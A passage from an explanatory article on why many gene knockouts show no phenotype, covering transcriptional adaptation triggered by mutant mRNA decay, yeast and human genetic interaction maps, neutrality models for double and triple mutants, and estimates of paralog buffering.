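In the yeast pairs described earlier, a paralog's output rose when the cell ran short of what the two genes produced, but a shortage does not trigger the rise in the following zebrafish mutants. Rossi's team found that embryos with a mutated *vegfaa* gene raised the activity of its paralog *vegfab*, while normal embryos whose Vegfaa protein was blocked did not. For *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (2019), El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues injected normal messenger RNA into four kinds of zebrafish mutant so that the embryos could make the missing protein again, and the related genes stayed just as active.

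The destruction of the faulty messenger RNA triggers the response, which biologists call transcriptional adaptation. A quality-control system called nonsense-mediated decay breaks down messenger RNA that contains an early stop signal. The 2017 review *Genetic compensation* describes an early hint that this system might be involved. Of two mutations in the zebrafish gene *mt2*, the one whose messenger RNA decayed more had the milder effect, and interfering with the decay made the effect worse.

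In 2019 El-Brolosy and colleagues tested in three ways whether the decay of a mutant gene's messenger RNA raises the activity of related genes. They found two mutants with early stop signals whose messenger RNA hardly decayed, and neither showed the response. They then disabled *upf1*, a gene that the decay system needs, in three mutants that did show it, and the response disappeared. Finally, they injected normal embryos with *hif1ab* or *vegfaa* RNA that lacked the protective cap at its front end, so that cells would destroy it quickly. This raised the activity of related genes, but not when the researchers added a sequence to the RNA that resists the enzyme that destroys it. In these cases, decay was necessary for the response and enough to cause it.

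Genes are more likely to respond if their sequences resemble the decaying mRNA. In three lines of mouse cells, each with a different gene knocked out, at least 50% of the genes with a similar sequence became more active, compared with at most 21% of other genes. To test whether sequence mattered, the team made uncapped RNA from only the parts of *hif1ab* that resemble its relative *epas1a*. This RNA increased the activity of *epas1a*, whereas RNA made from the other parts did not.

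These results did not explain how the breakdown of faulty messenger RNA in the cytoplasm could affect genes in the nucleus. El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, looked for the connection in mouse cells with an *Actg1* mutation that makes the paralog *Actg2* more active. They first gave the cells a working copy of *Actg1*, so that a lack of its protein could not affect the result. They then knocked out genes across the genome, one per cell, and looked for cells in which *Actg2* was less active. Among RNA-binding proteins, the strongest effect came from ILF3, which moves between the cytoplasm and the nucleus. Without ILF3, *Actg2* activity fell in the mutant cells but not in normal ones. The faulty messenger RNA still decayed, so ILF3 must act after that step.

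To find which part of the *Actg1* messenger RNA causes the response, the team divided it into overlapping pieces of 237 letters, each starting one letter after the last, and put them into RNAs designed to decay. The pieces that raised *Actg2* shared a 75-letter stretch. That stretch was enough by itself, and deleting it from the cells' own mutated *Actg1* gene strongly reduced the response. The stretch includes 20 consecutive letters that match *Actg2* exactly. Changing three or four letters in the part that closely matches *Actg2* abolished the effect, while similar changes in the part that matches less closely only weakened it.

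The team's proposed mechanism relies on antisense RNA, which cells make by copying the opposite strand of a gene's DNA. A fragment of *Actg1* can pair with antisense RNA at the *Actg2* gene because their sequences are complementary. The fragment would bring ILF3 with it, and ILF3 would recruit proteins that make the gene easier to copy. In support of this, when the researchers fused ILF3 to a protein they could steer to *Actg2* antisense RNA, *Actg2* became more active in cells with no mutation. Destroying the antisense RNA also raised *Actg2* activity, even without ILF3, so some of the response may come from removing something that suppresses the gene.

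The role of the natural fragments is the least certain part of the account. The team tested nine short pieces of the 75-letter stretch that they had found attached to ILF3 in the nucleus. Only three raised *Actg2* when added to normal cells. Each had a mild effect alone, and the three together had a stronger one.

### Knockouts that leave no messenger RNA

If decaying messenger RNA triggers the response, a mutant that makes no messenger RNA from the gene should not show it. The 2019 team tested this by deleting either the whole gene or its promoter, the stretch of DNA where copying begins. In most cases the related genes did not become more active, and in the *egfl7* mutants the activity of the emilin genes increased less than before. The new mutants also had more severe phenotypes than mutants in which the same genes' messenger RNA decayed.

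| Gene | Mutant with decaying messenger RNA | Mutant with no messenger RNA |
|---|---|---|
| *egfl7* (zebrafish) | Normal blood vessels | Pronounced vascular defects |
| *hbegfa* (zebrafish) | Normal blood flow | Slow blood flow |
| *alcama* (zebrafish) | Normal heart shape | Elongated ventricle |
| *vegfaa* (zebrafish) | Milder artery defects | More severe artery defects |
| *Rela* (mouse cells) | Fewer deaths after an inflammatory signal | More deaths after the same signal |
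| *Actb* (mouse cells) | Longer protrusions | Shorter protrusions |

A large deletion can also cause harm by removing more than the intended gene. The zebrafish *egfl7* gene contains the sequence for a microRNA, a short RNA that regulates other genes, and deleting the whole gene would presumably remove that too. Rossi's team cites a 2008 study in which researchers altered the same region in mice and attributed the resulting vascular defects to the loss of the corresponding microRNA. The *egfl7* deletion is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. However, the other five genes show the same pattern, and it would be a surprising coincidence if every deletion had destroyed something else important.

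Other researchers have since used the same test. *HoxB-derived hoxba and hoxbb clusters are essential for the anterior–posterior positioning* describes zebrafish that lacked a group of genes called *hoxba*. These fish still had pectoral fins when a small mutation shifted the reading frame of another gene, *hoxb5b*. The researchers then deleted *hoxb5b* entirely. Of 120 embryos from the cross, about seven or eight should have inherited both defects. Three had no pectoral fins, and the rest of those expected to have both defects had shortened fins. Deleting the whole gene thus revealed a phenotype, but its severity varied between animals.

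*Zebrafish and CRISPR*, a 2026 review, recommends comparing two independent mutants of a gene, such as one with a small shift in the reading frame and one with a larger deletion. If only the mutant with the larger deletion has a phenotype, transcriptional adaptation is a likely reason. If neither has a phenotype, the gene may still have a backup, since a mutant without the gene's messenger RNA can respond to a shortage of the gene's product.

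### How common the response is

Mellis, Melzer and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of and gene regulatory constraints on transcriptional adaptation in single cells*, searched published data on human and mouse cells for signs of the response. They had usable data for 74 knocked-out genes. For 16 of these (22%), paralogs of the missing gene became more active significantly more often than randomly chosen genes with similar normal activity did.

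That figure could be too high or too low. The team counted a result as a hit if it had less than a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance, so as many as seven of the 16 could be false positives. But the method also missed two of the three genes for which the 2019 experiments had already found a response. The data also cannot show whether the paralogs became more active because of the mutant gene's messenger RNA or because the cell was short of the gene's product. Only a comparison with mutants that make no messenger RNA could separate the two.

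Mellis and colleagues found no relationship between how much a paralog's activity rose and how closely its whole sequence matched the missing gene's. The later discovery of a 75-letter trigger may explain this, because two genes can share a short stretch and differ nearly everywhere else. The survey also offers some evidence that the response protects cells. When the missing gene controlled other genes, 10% of those genes changed in activity if a paralog had become more active, compared with 34% if none had. The 10% figure comes from only four pairs of paralogs.

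El-Brolosy and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of disabling 84 genes in a human leukemia cell line. Cutting a gene with CRISPR usually produces a faulty message that decays, whereas CRISPR interference prevents the message from being made. They found 754 pairs of genes in which cutting one raised the activity of the other by at least half, and by clearly more than interference did. But they also found 2,559 pairs with a larger rise after interference, which transcriptional adaptation cannot explain. The two methods evidently differ for other reasons too, so some of the 754 pairs may not be cases of transcriptional adaptation. The team checked five of the 754 and confirmed all five. In each, the increase disappeared when the cells lacked either *UPF1* or ILF3.

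The response can also depend on an animal's age or a cell's maturity. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports that mutations in one gene of the amyloid precursor family raised the activity of related genes in zebrafish and in immature human nerve cells. The study did not detect this response in more mature nerve cells or in the adult zebrafish brain. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a 2024 review, describes the reverse pattern, in which older fish compensated and younger mutants did not.

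The evidence in people is only suggestive. Rossi's team notes that some healthy Icelanders have no working copy of *EGFL7*, but nobody had checked whether their emilin genes were more active. The 2019 paper cites a study of Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, in which the person with the mildest form had very little of the faulty messenger RNA. Transcriptional adaptation could explain this, but a simpler explanation could be that less faulty messenger RNA produces less faulty protein to interfere with the normal protein.

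Yeast does not appear to use transcriptional adaptation much, if at all. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* (Marszałek, Babik and colleagues, 2026) examined 282 wild strains that, between them, had one normal and one truncated copy of 598 genes. The truncated copies produced less messenger RNA than the normal ones, as expected if the decay system was working. But the normal copies were typically about 8% less active than in other strains, and paralogs were about 6% less active. The only increase was among the genes with the steadiest activity, and it was less than 3%.

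These strains still had a working copy of each gene, so they had less need to compensate, but need does not trigger transcriptional adaptation, and zebrafish with one faulty copy show a weaker form of it. Yeast may lack the machinery. It has neither ILF3 nor the small-RNA system that roundworms use instead. It also breaks down faulty messenger RNAs from one end, one nucleotide at a time, whereas animals usually cut them in the middle first, which may leave more usable fragments.

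Transcriptional adaptation could hardly explain the healthy strains in the yeast deletion collection, even if yeast had the machinery for it. Each strain lacks the whole coding sequence of its target gene, so it has no faulty message to break down. In the HAP1 screens and many of the animal knockouts, by contrast, small cuts often leave a message with an early stop signal.

Some morpholinos are certainly toxic, as the rival explanation holds, and the 2024 review concludes that side effects often account for the difference between knockdowns and mutants. Kok's comparison cannot separate the two explanations, since both predict healthy mutants and sick knockdowns. Rossi's test can, one gene at a time. A morpholino that harms only embryos with a working target gene is probably acting through that gene, while one that harms mutants just as much is not. For *egfl7*, the result favors compensation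 at low doses, but *p53* rose at higher doses, so the same morpholino could easily have given a misleading result.

### Compensation by new mutations

A population can also recover from the loss of a gene over many generations, as new mutations arise and spread. *Beyond Mendel* (Tautz, Pallares and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 180 yeast genotypes measurably harmed by gene knockouts. About two-thirds evolved back to nearly normal fitness through mutations elsewhere in the genome. *E. coli* bacteria with mutations in basic metabolic genes have also recovered through laboratory evolution, which rewired their metabolism.

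How fast this happens depends on how sick the strain was. Suppose a knockout grows at 90% of the normal rate, and one cell in a million acquires a mutation that restores normal growth. By the formula used for the barcode tests, the descendants of that cell increase relative to the rest by a factor of $2^{0.1n}$ in $n$ generations. They equal the rest in number when

$$2^{0.1n}=10^6,\qquad n\approx 200.$$

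At 90 minutes a generation, that takes less than two weeks. If the knockout grows at only 70% of the normal rate, it takes about 66 generations, or four days. In the first example, the ratio of restored cells to the others would rise less than threefold over the 15 generations of a barcode test. Recovery is therefore more likely to mislead a geneticist if it happens before the test, while a laboratory is making the strain or growing it repeatedly.

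Compensating mutations spread only if the knockout did harm, because they give no advantage to a strain that already grows normally. This process can therefore make a harmful knockout appear harmless, but it cannot explain why a newly made knockout has no effect. Making the deletion again and testing the new strain promptly would show whether the knockout was harmless from the start.

### What the comparison measures

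Besides lacking the gene, a mutant may have more active related genes or new mutations. Comparing it with a normal organism measures the combined effect of all these changes, so the comparison may not show what the missing gene alone contributed.

Let $F(g,r)$ be an organism's health on some measure, where $g$ is 1 if the gene works and 0 if it does not, and $r$ is 1 if the organism has responded to the loss and 0 if it has not. The harm from losing the gene alone is

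$$F(1,0)-F(0,0),$$

but a mutant that has responded shows only

$$F(1,0)-F(0,1).$$

If the normal organism scores 1, a mutant that doesn't respond to the loss scores 0.6, and a mutant that does respond scores 0.98, then losing the gene appears to lower the score by 2%, although the gene was contributing 40%. The drop should be closer to 40% in a mutant that makes no messenger RNA from the gene, though other responses may still hide part of the gene's contribution.

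The smaller figure is the right one for a doctor whose patient has an early stop signal in a gene, because the doctor needs to know how people with that mutation fare, including any response their cells make. A biologist who wants to know what the protein does in a normal embryo needs the larger figure. The type of mutation matters as well as the gene, because two fish can lack the same protein and only one of them may be ill.

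## What happens when two genes are removed together

If one gene hides the loss of another, deleting both should expose the damage, as it did with *CPA1* and *CAN1*.

Hartman, Garvik and Hartwell (2001), in *Principles for the buffering of genetic variation*, used double mutants to work out where buffering comes from. They concluded that a gene's buffers are most often a few other genes in the same biochemical process, although genes in other processes can also help. As Karagiannis (2025) recounts in *A mathematical framework for the quantitative analysis of genetic buffering*, the reasoning was that if two genes buffer each other, an organism can tolerate damage to either one as long as the other works fully, so only losing both should be lethal. Hartwell's group therefore suggested searching whole genomes for such pairs. Researchers who study neural networks use the same logic when they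 ablate two components together.

Deleting a spore-making gene should be harmless in rich medium, whatever else the cell lacks. If the cell needs what a gene does but something else compensates for its loss, deleting another gene or set of genes as well should reveal that need. This test doesn't show how the other gene compensates. It could be a paralog, part of an alternative pathway, or a gene that became more active through transcriptional adaptation.

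### Calculating an interaction

A genetic interaction is a double knockout whose fitness differs from what the two single knockouts predict. Let $f_i$ and $f_j$ be the fitness of the single knockouts and $f_{ij}$ that of the double knockout. Yeast geneticists usually calculate the interaction as

$$\varepsilon_{ij}=f_{ij}-f_i f_j.$$

The product $f_if_j$ is the right expectation if each loss slows growth by the same proportion whether or not the other gene is present. In Karagiannis's example, one mutant grows at 0.7 of the normal rate and the other at 0.5. The second mutation should halve whatever growth rate the first leaves, so the expected fitness is $0.7\times0.5=0.35$. If the double mutant grows at 0.20, the interaction is negative ($\varepsilon=-0.15$). If it grows at 0.50, the interaction is positive ($\varepsilon=+0.15$). At 0.35 there is no interaction, even though the double mutant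 grows more slowly than either single mutant.

In synthetic lethality, only the double knockout dies. If both single knockouts grow normally, the expected fitness is 1 and the interaction is −1, the lowest possible value.

The toy metabolic network described earlier can produce interactions of both signs. Enzyme 1 makes molecule B directly, while enzymes 2 and 3 make it in two steps.

| Units of B for full growth | Enzymes lost | Expected fitness | Actual fitness | Interaction |
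|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 and 2 | 0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| 12 | 2 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.83 | +0.14 |

Enzymes 1 and 2 belong to parallel routes. Losing both leaves the cell with no way to make B, so the interaction is negative. Enzymes 2 and 3 belong to the same route, so once one is missing, losing the other does no further harm. This produces a positive interaction at a demand of 12 but none at a demand of 5, where both single knockouts already grow at the full rate and the double knockout can't do better. Two knockouts that each have no effect alone can therefore have a strong negative interaction but hardly ever a positive one, so the evidence for buffering comes from the negative interactions.

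In real cells, the pattern is less tidy. In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues looked at protein complexes, groups of proteins that work as one machine. Of 97 complexes encoded mostly by nonessential genes, 20 had more positive interactions among their members than expected by chance, and five had more negative ones. Of 44 encoded mostly by essential genes, 35 had more negative interactions than expected, and none had more positive ones.

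The difference probably arises because the team could not delete essential genes and instead used temperature-sensitive mutants, grown at a temperature where the gene still partly works. A complex may still function with one damaged part but fail with two. The rule that genes in the same pathway interact positively therefore applies best when the genes' function is lost completely.

The reverse inference, from a positive interaction to a shared pathway, is also weak. *TheCellMap.org* (Usaj, Tan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the vast majority of positive interactions link genes that are not in the same nonessential pathway or even related in function. Some mutations delay cell division, which may give the cell time to correct a second defect. Others weaken the proteasome, the machine that breaks down unwanted proteins, so the cell keeps more of a faulty but still useful protein. Costanzo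 and colleagues attribute 46% of the positive interactions among essential genes to defects in the cell cycle or in protein maintenance.

### What counts as no interaction

Multiplying the fitnesses of the two single knockouts is one way to predict how a double knockout should grow if the genes do not interact. Geneticists call such a rule a neutrality model, and the choice of model can change whether an interaction is classed as positive or negative.

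| Rule | Expected fitness | Result for 0.7 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | the smaller of $f_i$ and $f_j$ | 0.50 |
| Parallel | $1/(1/f_i+1/f_j-1)$ | 0.41 |
| Product | $f_i f_j$ | 0.35 |
| Additive | $f_i+f_j-1$ | 0.20 |

A double mutant that grew at 0.38 would have a positive interaction under the product and additive rules but a negative one under the other two. The minimum rule assumes that the slowest process alone limits growth, while the additive rule assumes that each mutation subtracts a fixed amount from growth.

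Karagiannis proposed the parallel rule, which uses the ratio of the growth a mutant loses to the growth it keeps. A mutant with 0.7 of normal growth has lost 0.3, so its ratio is 0.43, and a mutant with 0.5 of normal growth has a ratio of 1. If neither mutation needs the other to take effect, the ratios add up to 1.43. The double mutant then loses 1.43 units of growth for each unit it keeps, which leaves it with $1/2.43=0.41$ of normal growth. Despite its name, the rule does not assume that the genes belong to parallel pathways.

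Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim (2025), in *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, tested the other three rules on the large yeast data set. They reasoned that most pairs of genes should not interact, so a good rule should be right for the typical pair. Among double mutants whose healthier single mutant had a fitness of 0.72, the product rule's predictions were too high by a median of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 16.8 points too high for the minimum rule and 9.8 points too low for the additive rule. The product rule also did best for both essential and nonessential genes, and at different temperatures.

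Karagiannis tested the parallel rule on an older yeast data set of about 6.6 million crosses, using the 77,401 in which both mutants had a fitness between 0.1 and 0.9 and there was little sign of an interaction. The product rule tended to predict too little growth for these crosses (a median standardized error of 0.28), and the parallel rule too much (−0.49). Karagiannis concluded that some pairs follow one rule and some the other. A hybrid that used whichever rule fitted each pair better had a median error of −0.08.

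The hybrid's success is weak evidence for the parallel rule, because choosing the better of two predictions after seeing the result would reduce the errors even if no pair followed that rule. The results of Fuentes Valenzuela and colleagues also count against the parallel rule as a general replacement for the product rule. If one mutant has a fitness of 0.72 and the other has a fitness from 0.3 to 0.72, the parallel rule predicts 4 to 6 points more growth than the product rule. If most pairs followed the parallel rule, the product rule's typical error should have been about that large.

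Yet the simplest growth model that Fuentes Valenzuela and colleagues studied leads to the parallel rule. In this model, a cell divides a fixed supply of protein between making raw materials, with efficiency $k_n$, and assembling them into new proteins, with efficiency $k_t$. It grows fastest when the two processes keep pace with each other, and its growth rate is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{k_n}+\frac{1}{k_t}}.$$

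If one mutation lowers $k_n$ and another lowers $k_t$, each adds its own amount to the denominator, which gives exactly the parallel rule. The team treats the model as partial support for the product rule because the two rules nearly agree when the mutations are mild. For two mutants at 0.9, the product rule gives 0.81 and the parallel rule gives 0.82.

The choice of rule matters when both single knockouts do harm. If one has no effect ($f_i=1$), all four rules predict that the double knockout will grow at the rate $f_j$.

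### The yeast map

Costanzo and colleagues built their map by crossing a strain carrying one mutation with an array of thousands of others. Robots selected offspring that carried both mutations, and the team used the size of each colony to measure fitness. The team analyzed about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes and found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, so about 4% of the combinations interacted. For most of its analyses, the team counted an interaction only if fitness differed from the expected value by more than 0.08 and the probability that chance alone would produce the difference was below 5%.

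The average gene had about 100 negative and 65 positive interactions. Essential genes had about five times as many as nonessential ones, and mutants that grew slowly had more than those that grew well. Genes with many interactions also tended to encode abundant proteins with several functions. Genes whose knockout has no effect should therefore tend to have fewer interactions than other genes.

Even so, about 10,000 pairs of nonessential genes were synthetically lethal. These pairs involved about 3,300 genes, roughly three times as many as are essential on their own. Each of these genes must do something in the medium the team used, because deleting it kills a cell that lacks the right partner gene. But some may slow growth when deleted alone, so they can't all be counted as knockouts with no phenotype.

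About 1,000 genes had few interactions, and most of these were nonessential. The activity of the genes with the fewest interactions varied more between environments, and their sequences showed weaker signs of selection, which suggests that yeast needs many of them only under particular conditions. Others may have so many substitutes that removing a second gene still has no visible effect. Costanzo and colleagues give the example of a family of transporters that shows few interactions and has several members that can do similar work.

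The map supports Hartman's conclusion about where buffers come from, but mainly for strong buffering. Of the negative interactions between nonessential genes, 43% linked genes that the map grouped into the same complex, process or cell compartment, and the rest linked more distant genes. Stronger interactions were more likely to link genes closely related in function.

Genes that work together tend to have similar interactions, so researchers can also use the map to infer what a poorly understood gene might do. Six such genes, including *MTC2* and *MAY24*, had strong negative interactions with *ARO1*, which yeast needs to make certain amino acids. *ARO1* also interacted negatively with *BAP2* and *TAT1*, which encode transporters that import those amino acids. Costanzo and colleagues therefore suspected that the six genes help with importing. In strains that lacked them, the Bap2 transporter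 was in the wrong place and the cells took up less of the amino acid phenylalanine. The genes for making these amino acids and the genes for importing them can thus partly compensate for each other's loss, as *CPA1* and *CAN1* do for arginine.

Some interactions may be attributed to the wrong gene, because deleting one gene can damage its neighbor. Usaj and colleagues estimate that this could affect the interaction patterns of 392 genes, less than 7% of those tested.

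### The map of a human cell

*Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles* presents the human map. Researchers made 222 lines of HAP1 cells, each lacking one "query" gene, and disrupted about 17,000 other genes in every line. Of the roughly 4 million pairs tested, 88,933 (about 2%) interacted. The map covers about 2.5% of all possible pairs, according to the University of Bonn's *Understanding How Genes Interact* (2026).

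The team scored each pair by how much a guide's abundance changed in the query line compared with normal cells, on a logarithmic scale. This method has its own built-in neutrality model. By the barcode formula, the logarithm of a knockout's relative abundance among normal cells changes by $(f_j-1)n$ in $n$ generations. Over the same time in a query line, it changes by $(f_{ij}-f_i)n$. The difference is

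$$(f_{ij}-f_i-f_j+1)n,$$

which is zero when the additive rule holds. If each population instead goes through $n$ of its own generations, the difference is $(f_{ij}/f_i-f_j)n$, which is zero when the product rule holds.

Working with logarithms can also create false interactions between harmless knockouts. Lin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025), in *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells*, predicted the effect of each double knockout in their own screens by adding the logarithmic changes of the two single knockouts. If, by chance, two harmless knockouts both appear to grow slightly better than normal, the predicted growth of the double knockout is higher still. A double knockout that grows normally then looks like a negative interaction. The team thinks this explains two of its apparently strong interactions, both involving the gene *RDH14*.

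In the HAP1 map, as in the yeast map, genes with similar interactions form groups that match protein complexes, biological processes and cell compartments. Gene pairs with a negative interaction in one species were more likely than chance to have one in the other, but positive interactions showed no such agreement. The human gene *PTAR1* had interactions resembling those of the yeast gene *ECM9*. Yeast dies without *ECM9*, but the researchers kept it alive by adding *PTAR1* and a second human gene, *RABGGTB*.

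*A global genetic interaction map of a human cell reveals conserved principles*, an earlier version of the study, reports thousands of extreme interactions, including synthetic lethal ones. In the published version, the researchers call an interaction synthetic lethal if the knockout's abundance falls by less than about 30% in normal cells but by more than half in the query line, among other requirements. Cells can become that much less abundant by growing slowly, without dying, so these pairs are not all strictly lethal.

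Billmann told the University of Bonn that seemingly dispensable genes belong to a system "that evolution has built to make a cell more robust." The interactions are good evidence that the genes contribute to robustness, but this could be a by-product of their other functions.

### Buffering by three or more genes

If any one of three genes can do a vital job, a map of double knockouts will show no interaction among them, because the cell dies only when it loses all three.

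Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, looked for such cases by crossing strains that already had two mutations with an array of 1,182 single mutants. They mostly avoided genes with paralogs, so the results say little about buffering within gene families. To separate a three-gene effect from the effects of the pairs, they used the score

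$$\tau_{ijk}=f_{ijk}-f_i f_j f_k-\varepsilon_{ij}f_k-\varepsilon_{ik}f_j-\varepsilon_{jk}f_i.$$

For the three interchangeable genes, every single and double knockout has a fitness of 1, so the pair interactions are all zero. The triple knockout has a fitness of 0, which gives $\tau=-1$. If instead genes $i$ and $j$ are synthetically lethal and gene $k$ interacts with neither, the triple knockout still has a fitness of 0, but $\varepsilon_{ij}=-1$ already accounts for that, so $\tau=0$.

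The team found negative three-gene interactions in 3,196 of 195,666 triple mutants (1.6%), and negative two-gene interactions in 2.3% of the double mutants in the same experiments. The researchers checked one screen in detail and estimated that about 20% of the three-gene interactions were false and that they had missed about 40% of the real ones. The three-gene interactions tended to be weaker than the two-gene ones and to link more distant processes. In about two-thirds of them, at least one pair of the three genes already had an interaction. In the remaining third, no pair did, so testing only pairs would have given no sign of them.

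Yeast has about 2,000 times as many possible gene triples as pairs, and Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that it has about 100 times as many three-gene interactions as two-gene ones. Applying the 1.6% rate to all triples would give a much larger number, presumably because many of the pairs the team chose for the experiment were unusually rich in interactions.

The choice of neutrality model matters here too, even when every single knockout is harmless. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* calls Kuzmin's score "chimeric" and compares it with a purely multiplicative one, using yeast data on 189,340 triples. Suppose three single knockouts grow normally and each double knockout grows at 0.8. Kuzmin's score subtracts 0.2 for each pair, predicting 0.4 for the triple knockout. A multiplicative rule predicts $0.8^3=0.51$. A triple knockout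 that grew at 0.45 would have a positive interaction by Kuzmin's score and a negative one by the multiplicative rule.

Researchers have identified the third gene in some cases. The yeast proteins Asf1 and Cac1 both help to place histones on DNA. *Systematic triple-mutant analysis uncovers functional connectivity between pathways involved in chromosome regulation* reports that another protein, Rdh54, compensates when both are missing. Rdh54 also attached more strongly to the DNA and its packaging in the double mutant, which suggests that the cell was using it differently, not just relying on its normal function. Buffering can involve even more genes. *Highly Combinatorial Genetic Interaction Analysis Reveals a Multi-Drug Transporter Influence Network* cites interactions among four, five, seven and more than twenty genes.

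### Buffering that differs between strains

Costanzo's team mapped one strain of yeast under one set of conditions, and another strain may not have the same buffers. Karagiannis cites a comparison of two laboratory strains, S288C and Σ1278b, whose genomes differ about as much as those of two people. Forty-four genes were essential only in Σ1278b, and 13 only in S288C. A geneticist who worked only with S288C would class those 44 genes as dispensable, although deleting any one of them kills Σ1278b. Something else in the S288C genome presumably makes up for their loss, but the counts don't show whether it is one gene or several. Hartman and colleagues warned in 2001 that research on inbred organisms leaves out much of this natural variation.

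Human cell lines differ in the same way. Shen and colleagues found 42 interacting paralog pairs, 30 of which interacted in only one of two lines. Lin and colleagues tested eight cancer lines and found that losing both *SOS1* and *SOS2* severely harmed cells that depend on the growth-factor receptor EGFR. Cells with cancer-causing mutations in *KRAS* or *BRAF* tolerated the double loss, because those mutations keep the growth signal going without the *SOS* genes. Losing both *MAPK1* and *MAPK3*, which act at the end of the signaling chain, harmed all eight lines.

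A difference between cell lines may sometimes be a sign of a third buffering gene. Losing *KRAS* and *NRAS* together killed one EGFR-dependent line, PC9, but not another, MDA-MB-468. Lin and colleagues suggest that a related gene, *HRAS*, may have compensated in the second line, or that the guides may have failed to disable the genes. Disrupting all three genes in MDA-MB-468, and checking that the proteins had disappeared, would help decide between these explanations.

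## How much each explanation accounts for in yeast

A negative interaction can show that one gene hides the loss of another, but not what share of no-effect knockouts arise this way. Several groups have tried to estimate what share of yeast's harmless deletions each explanation accounts for. Their estimates for paralogs range from 15% to 75%, mostly because they analyzed different sets of genes.

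### Comparing duplicated genes with single ones

*Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations* (Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2003) uses growth data for nearly every single-gene deletion to compare genes that have a paralog with genes that have none. It estimates that paralogs compensate for at least a quarter of the deletions with no phenotype. *Buffering by gene duplicates* (Hannay, Marcotte and Vogel, 2008) gives the estimate as a range of 23–59% and lists estimates of 15–28% from other studies.

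This kind of estimate compares genes that have a paralog with genes that don't, so it doesn't require knowing why any particular strain is healthy. Suppose a yeast has 1,000 genes with a paralog and 1,000 without, and deletion is harmless for 650 of the first group and 400 of the second. If the groups differ only in having a paralog, about 400 of the first group would have been harmless to lose anyway, and paralogs account for the other 250, or 24% of the 1,050 harmless deletions. At the other extreme, paralogs might account for all 650, or 62%. These invented numbers give limits close to the published 23% and 59%.

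In general, if $N_d$ genes have a paralog and $N_s$ do not, and deletion is harmless for a fraction $p_d$ of the first group and $p_s$ of the second, the lower limit is

$$\frac{N_d(p_d-p_s)}{N_dp_d+N_sp_s}.$$

The share each explanation accounts for depends heavily on what counts as harmless. Hannay and colleagues counted any knockout that the strain survived. Their yeast data covered 5,318 genes, of which 952 were essential and 2,531 had a paralog. Strains were 12% more likely to survive losing a gene with a paralog than one without, at about 87% against 78%. By the formula, paralogs then account for about 235 of the 4,366 surviving strains, or 5%. The same 235 genes make up about 42% of the duplicated genes that would have been essential without a paralog.

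Yeast is also unusual in how much it benefits from paralogs. Of the 11 organisms that Hannay and colleagues compared, only the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* showed a larger benefit (13%). In fruit fly cells the benefit was 1%, and mice were slightly less likely to survive losing a gene with a paralog than one without. The mouse data came from separate experiments on genes that researchers had chosen for their own reasons, so that result may not hold for mouse genes in general.

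### Whether unimportant genes duplicate more often

The calculation assumes that duplicated genes would matter as much as other genes if they had no paralog. *Duplication and Retention Biases of Essential and Non-Essential Genes* describes a test of this assumption by He and Zhang. They took genes with no paralog in baker's yeast and checked whether the corresponding gene had duplicated in another yeast species. The genes that had duplicated in the other species were more often non-essential. Backup by a paralog cannot explain this, since none of these genes has one in baker's yeast.

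The same paper reports a similar pattern in roundworms. Only 4.5% of young duplicate pairs proved essential when researchers knocked down both members, compared with 13.4% of worm genes overall. The rate stayed low among pairs with no other detectable paralog, so compensation by more distant paralogs probably doesn't fully explain it.

One possible reason is dosage. A cell that can do without a gene's product may also tolerate twice the usual amount, while doubling an essential product may upset a balance. *Biological causal links on physiological and evolutionary time scales* describes this as reverse causation, in which dispensability leads to duplication.

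Even a modest bias of this kind changes the estimate substantially. In the invented example, if 500 rather than 400 of the duplicated genes would have been harmless to lose anyway, the share due to paralogs drops from 24% to 14%.

Besides the link with sequence similarity mentioned earlier, Gu and colleagues found that deleting the more active copy in a pair was more likely to cause severe harm. Both findings seem to favor real backup, but each could have another explanation. The most similar pairs tend to be the youngest, and young pairs in worms are often unimportant even when both copies are deleted. A more active gene may also matter more whether or not it has a paralog.

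The double deletions described earlier are better evidence because they test backup directly. DeLuna's results showed no sign of the bias among metabolic genes from the genome duplication, so the bias may be a bigger problem for genes that duplicated one at a time.

### Calculating and measuring metabolism

Metabolic genes are easier to sort, because a researcher can check whether a reaction is running. In 2004, Papp, Pal and Hurst used flux balance analysis to do this in *Metabolic network analysis of the causes and evolution of enzyme dispensability*. Their model correctly predicted the effect of a knockout for 88% of the genes they studied. They attributed 37–68% of dispensable genes to reactions that carry no flux in the medium, 15–28% to a second gene for the same reaction, and 4–17% to rerouting flux through other reactions.

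Blank, Kuepfer and Sauer (2005), in *Large-scale 13C-flux analysis reveals mechanistic principles of metabolic network robustness*, measured the flow of material through yeast metabolism instead of only calculating it. They fed the yeast glucose in which a fifth of the molecules contained a heavy form of carbon. Different metabolic routes leave the heavy atoms in different patterns in the cell's amino acids, so the patterns show how much material took each route. They combined these measurements with a model of 672 genes and concluded that 339 of 745 distinct reactions were active during growth on glucose. The genes for the idle reactions, 45% of the known metabolic genes, were not needed under that condition.

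In yeast, 105 of the active reactions had a possible detour and 234 had none. Of 367 knockouts of genes for active reactions, 140 were lethal and 227 were not. Among the mutants whose survival could be explained, paralogs accounted for about 75% and alternative pathways for about 25%.

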